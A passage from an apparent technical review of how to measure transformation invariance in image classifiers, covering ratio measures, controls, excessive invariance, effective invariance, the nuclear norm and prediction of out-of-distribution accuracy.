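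Ratios can easily be infinite when images show centred objects on a black background, such as digits. A filter near the edge of the image gives the same response to every centred digit, but its response changes when a shift moves part of a digit to the edge.

The ratio can also be misleading when both distances are very small. If rotated versions of a photograph lie 0.000001 apart and different photographs lie 0.00001 apart, the ratio is 0.10, the same as A's, even though the network barely responds to any of the photographs. Reporting both distances along with the ratio helps reveal this, as does comparing the distance between photographs with the distance between familiar digits. If the digits lie 2.0 apart, the network has clearly stopped responding to the new images.

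The ratio that indicates no invariance also depends on the definition. In the example it is 1, because both distances are between pairs of images. Kvinge and colleagues measured the distance from each version to the orbit average, which is shorter than the distance between two versions. If the eight versions of an image differed as much as eight unrelated images, their ratio would be about 0.66 in a representation with many dimensions. A value of 0.6 would then indicate almost no invariance.

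### What each comparison rules out

An untrained network with the same architecture shows how much apparent invariance comes from the design, the random starting weights and the test images. But separating the effect of augmentation from that of training in general requires a trained control, a network trained in the same way, for the same number of steps, on unaltered images, as in the Transforms-2D experiments of Speicher and colleagues.

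One can also compare a network's response to the transformation used in training with its response to transformations that were not. A network that has learned to ignore rotation should respond less to a rotation than to an unrelated change of similar size. If it responds equally little to both, it may be insensitive to image changes in general.

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, used this approach for smooth deformations, which stretch an image slightly as if it were printed on a rubber sheet. They compared each deformation with random noise that changed the pixels by the same total amount:

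R = typical value of ‖f(deformed x) − f(x)‖² / typical value of ‖f(x + noise) − f(x)‖²

The typical value is the median, which a few extreme images can't distort. Halving all of a network's outputs divides both the numerator and denominator of R by four, so R stays the same.

Before training, R was close to 1, so the networks responded as much to deformations as to noise. After training, R was generally between 0.01 and 0.1 in modern architectures, and it depended only mildly on whether training included random shifts, crops and flips. Comparing augmented networks only with untrained ones would therefore make augmentation seem responsible for stability that ordinary training produces.

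Correcting for general sensitivity also made the measure a much better indicator of test error. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, R had a correlation of 0.97 with test error, while uncorrected stability had no strong correlation. The error was roughly 0.2 × √R, so an R of 0.01 corresponds to an error of about 2% and an R of 0.04 to about 4%. In a simple fully connected network, R started near 1 and rose during training.

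Petrini and colleagues measured R on familiar kinds of image, but the same comparison would work on distant ones. R depends on the transformation used for comparison. A network trained on noise responds little to noise, which would raise R even if the network handled deformations well. Invariance can also spread to related transformations, as it did from rotation to flips in Transforms-2D. Comparing with several unrelated transformations is safer than using one.

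None of these comparisons shows whether the network still responds to an image's content. One test is to replace a frog with a truck, ideally on the same background, and measure how much the output changes.

Another option is to freeze the representation and train a simple classifier on it with labelled photographs. If the classifier can't tell frogs from trucks, the representation may be stable only because it has lost the difference between them. A stricter version trains the classifier on upright photographs and tests it on rotated ones, so the classifier succeeds only if the representation is both informative and stable. The test still needs an untrained network for comparison, because a classifier can reach some accuracy even with random features.

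### Outputs that stay fixed when the content changes

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that even an accurate classifier can give the same output after an image has changed enough for a person to name a different class. They call this excessive invariance.

To find such images, they built a network that can run backwards. It turns an image into a list with as many numbers as the image has pixel values, without losing any information. The first few numbers are the logits, one for each class, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the logits from one image with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse to produce a new image.

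The new image looked like the one that had supplied the ignored numbers but had exactly the same logits as the other image. On ImageNet, the team could therefore replace a picture's visible content without changing any of the 1,000 class probabilities. The network was a reasonable classifier, with an error rate of 29.5% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, close to the 30.4% of a ResNet-18. An ordinary ResNet-152 can't run backwards, but the team used a gradient-based search to find images of the same kind for it, with approximately equal logits.

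These images show that such failures exist, but not how often they occur among natural photographs, because the researchers constructed them for the purpose.

Jacobsen and colleagues also fitted a second classifier to the numbers that the first one did not use, and it was more accurate than the logits. A simple classifier fitted to a frozen representation can therefore succeed by using information that has no effect on the network's own output. Its success shows that the representation contains the information, but a separate test is needed to show whether the output depends on it.

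The researchers blame the usual training loss, which a network can reduce by using only a few highly predictive features. To demonstrate this, they added a single pixel to each MNIST training digit, at a position that revealed the class. A ResNet made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8% of test digits without the pixel. When the background texture instead revealed the class in training and was random in testing, the test error rate was 87.8%.

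The pixel experiment suggests how misleading a rotation test could be. If someone rotated only the digit and left the pixel in place, a network that relied on the pixel would look almost perfectly invariant to rotation. Replacing the 4 with a 7 would reveal the problem, because the output would hardly change then either.

The team reduced excessive invariance by changing the training loss. A second classifier learns to predict the class from the ignored numbers, and the main network is trained to make it fail, which moves information about the class into the logits. This lowered the reversible network's error from 57.1% to 34.7% without the pixel and from 73.7% to 60.0% with random textures.

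Training for stability can make insensitivity worse. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small adversarial changes are more likely than ordinary ones to keep their prediction when the true class changes. This is another reason to test networks trained with an invariance penalty, such as those of Moskalev and colleagues, on images whose content has changed.

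### Requiring confidence

Content changes require a second set of images. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, tried to exclude insensitivity with a score that needs only the original images and their transformed versions. If a network assigns the same class to both, with probabilities p and p′, then

effective invariance = √(p × p′)

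If the predicted classes differ, the score is 0. The average over all test images is the network's effective invariance, and a higher score is better.

Suppose a ten-class network gives "cat" a probability of 90% when a picture is upright and 70% when it is on its side. Its effective invariance is 0.79. Another network gives "cat" 11% at every angle and every other class just under 10%. Its output does not change, so its softmax error is zero, but its effective invariance is only 0.11. Predictions close to the optimal constant solution therefore do not get a high effective invariance score, at least when the classes are balanced.

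Deng and colleagues calculated the score for 150 ImageNet models. One hundred were trained only on ImageNet, 15 were also trained on large collections of unlabelled images, and 35 were first trained on much larger datasets. The transformations were rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees and conversion to greyscale. The eight test sets were ImageNet's validation photographs, three versions of ImageNetV2, renditions, sketches, heavily blurred photographs, and natural photographs selected because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them.

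Models with higher effective invariance were usually more accurate, including on unfamiliar images. Effective invariance to both rotation and greyscale had correlations above 0.84 with rescaled accuracy. On the blurred and misclassified photographs, where more than half of the models were less than 20% accurate, ranking the models by invariance matched ranking them by accuracy less consistently, with rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.86. For 90 CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between rotation invariance and accuracy exceeded 0.90 on all three test sets.

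The score also tracked the accuracy of a single model across the corruptions in ImageNet-C. For each of six models, the correlation exceeded 0.90.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has no separate confidence term, correlated with accuracy much more weakly than effective invariance did on unfamiliar images. It measures the difference between two output distributions, so a lower value means more invariance, and its correlation with accuracy should be negative. The correlation was −0.86 on the ImageNet validation photographs but between −0.30 and 0.13 on three unfamiliar test sets. Effective invariance had correlations of 0.91 to 0.93 on all four. The researchers attribute the difference to hard images, for which a network often gives many classes similar probabilities. The divergence between two such outputs is small even when the predicted class changes.

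On the unfamiliar sets, effective invariance followed accuracy more closely than did average confidence or the share of images whose predicted class stayed the same, so confidence alone is not enough to explain the result.

A better classifier may simply recognise objects at more angles, so a high correlation does not mean that invariance caused the accuracy. The relationship also seems to depend on how a model was trained. Fourteen ResNet-50 networks trained with strong augmentation followed the general trend on validation photographs and renditions, but not on the misclassified photographs. Three that had trained on more data followed it on all three sets.

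Effective invariance also depends on the network's confidence, which is a drawback in a measure of invariance. If a network is exactly invariant by design, p and p′ are equal, so its score is just its average confidence. Doubling all the logits would raise the score without changing any prediction. A network that is rightly unsure about a strange image also gets a low score, however stable its output is.

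### Confident but constant

Taking confidence into account rules out networks that give every class a similar probability, but not networks that confidently predict the same class for every image. A network that gives "cat" a probability of 99% for every image has an effective invariance of 0.99. The noisy images that ResNet-152 labelled "bottle" show that predictions can collapse onto one class in practice.

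*Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness* (Ng, Cho and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler score with the same weakness. For each test example, the score is the share of ten altered copies that receive the most common prediction, so a constant classifier would score a perfect 1. The score correlated strongly with accuracy in tests on over 3,000 image and text models and more than 100 pairs of training and test domains. But the researchers had discarded models that failed to fit their training data, so the correlation does not show that the score can detect a model that has not learned its task.

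Detecting a constant classifier requires comparing its predictions for different images. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (Deng, Suh and colleagues, 2023) measured how evenly a model spread its predictions over the classes. On the corrupted versions of ImageNet, this evenness had a rank correlation above 0.95 with accuracy for each of four models. When a model's accuracy was low, it tended to assign most images to a few classes.

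The nuclear norm combines spread and confidence in a single number. To compute it, one writes the class probabilities as a matrix with one row per image, adds up the matrix's singular values, and divides by the largest possible total. The table gives examples with ten classes in which rotation does not change any prediction.

| Predictions | Effective invariance | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for every class, for every image | 0.10 | 0.10 |
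| 100% for the same class, for every image | 1 | 0.32 |
| 100% for one class, with images spread evenly over all ten | 1 | 1 |

Effective invariance gives the constant classifier a perfect score, while the nuclear norm does not.

Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared twelve such scores for ranking models without labels. For 65 CIFAR-10 networks tested on very noisy images, average confidence was almost useless, since its rank correlation with accuracy was only 0.05. The nuclear norm, which reflects the spread of predictions across classes, was very informative, with a correlation of 0.94. For tumour detection at a new hospital, the correlations were 0.19 for average confidence and 0.77 for the nuclear norm.

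An even spread of predictions across classes is desirable only if the classes are about equally common. On iWildCam, where some species appear far more often than others, one measure of spread had a correlation of −0.42 with model performance, compared with 0.91 for average confidence and 0.88 for the nuclear norm. In separate tests on ImageNet-C, the combined scores became less reliable when the rarest class had less than 40% as many images as the most common. We also have no reason to expect an even spread when a digit network is tested on photographs.

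Another score in the comparison could help to correct the softmax error. It subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the average prediction, where entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. The result equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each output and the overall average output. If one calculates it over all rotated versions of all images, it splits exactly into two parts:

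total variation in the output = softmax error + variation between the orbit averages of different images

Rotation can account for most of the variation in a network's output even when the softmax error is very low. If the error is 0.004 and the total variation is 0.005, rotation accounts for 80% of it. The researchers used the score to estimate accuracy, but dividing the softmax error by the total variation would correct the softmax output much as M corrects the representation. This ratio would have the same weakness as M when both numbers are close to zero.

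### Predicting accuracy on other datasets

Even a well-controlled measure of invariance may predict accuracy on new data poorly. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) compared robustness measures. They further trained nine ImageNet-trained architectures on other datasets, producing more than 31,000 networks, and tested these on 172 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets with the same classes. The datasets included photographs and drawings, wildlife camera images, and images of tissue from different hospitals.

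Of the measures taken on familiar data, ordinary accuracy best predicted accuracy on the unfamiliar dataset. Accuracy on synthetic corruptions also predicted it well, but mostly because networks that do well on clean images also do well on corrupted ones. After an adjustment for ordinary accuracy, similar to Taori and colleagues' effective robustness, corruption scores added little to the prediction and resistance to adversarial changes added almost nothing.

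Wenzel and colleagues' measure of invariance did not predict accuracy on unfamiliar images either. This does not contradict the results for effective invariance, because the two studies measured different things. Wenzel and colleagues used an algorithm to divide familiar images into groups and compared the network's predictions across the groups, without transforming any image. Deng and colleagues rotated or recoloured the unfamiliar images. However, they did not adjust for accuracy on familiar images, so it remains unclear how much effective invariance adds to a prediction based on that accuracy alone.

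Accuracy on other unfamiliar datasets for the same task was the best predictor, and it remained informative after the adjustment. A hospital that wants to know how a tumour detector will perform on its slides would therefore learn more from the detector's results at several other hospitals outside its training data than from its results on artificially blurred slides.

The relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on unfamiliar data also varied widely across pairs of datasets. For some pairs, the two rose together. For others, networks with nearly equal accuracy on familiar data had very different accuracy on unfamiliar data, all the networks failed on the unfamiliar data, or there was no clear pattern. Higher accuracy on familiar data never systematically came with lower accuracy on unfamiliar data.

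In the same experiments, with the full training sets, RandAugment and AugMix improved average accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on synthetic corruptions and by 2.0 points on the unfamiliar datasets. On ordinary test images, the gain was 0.1 points, too small to distinguish from chance.
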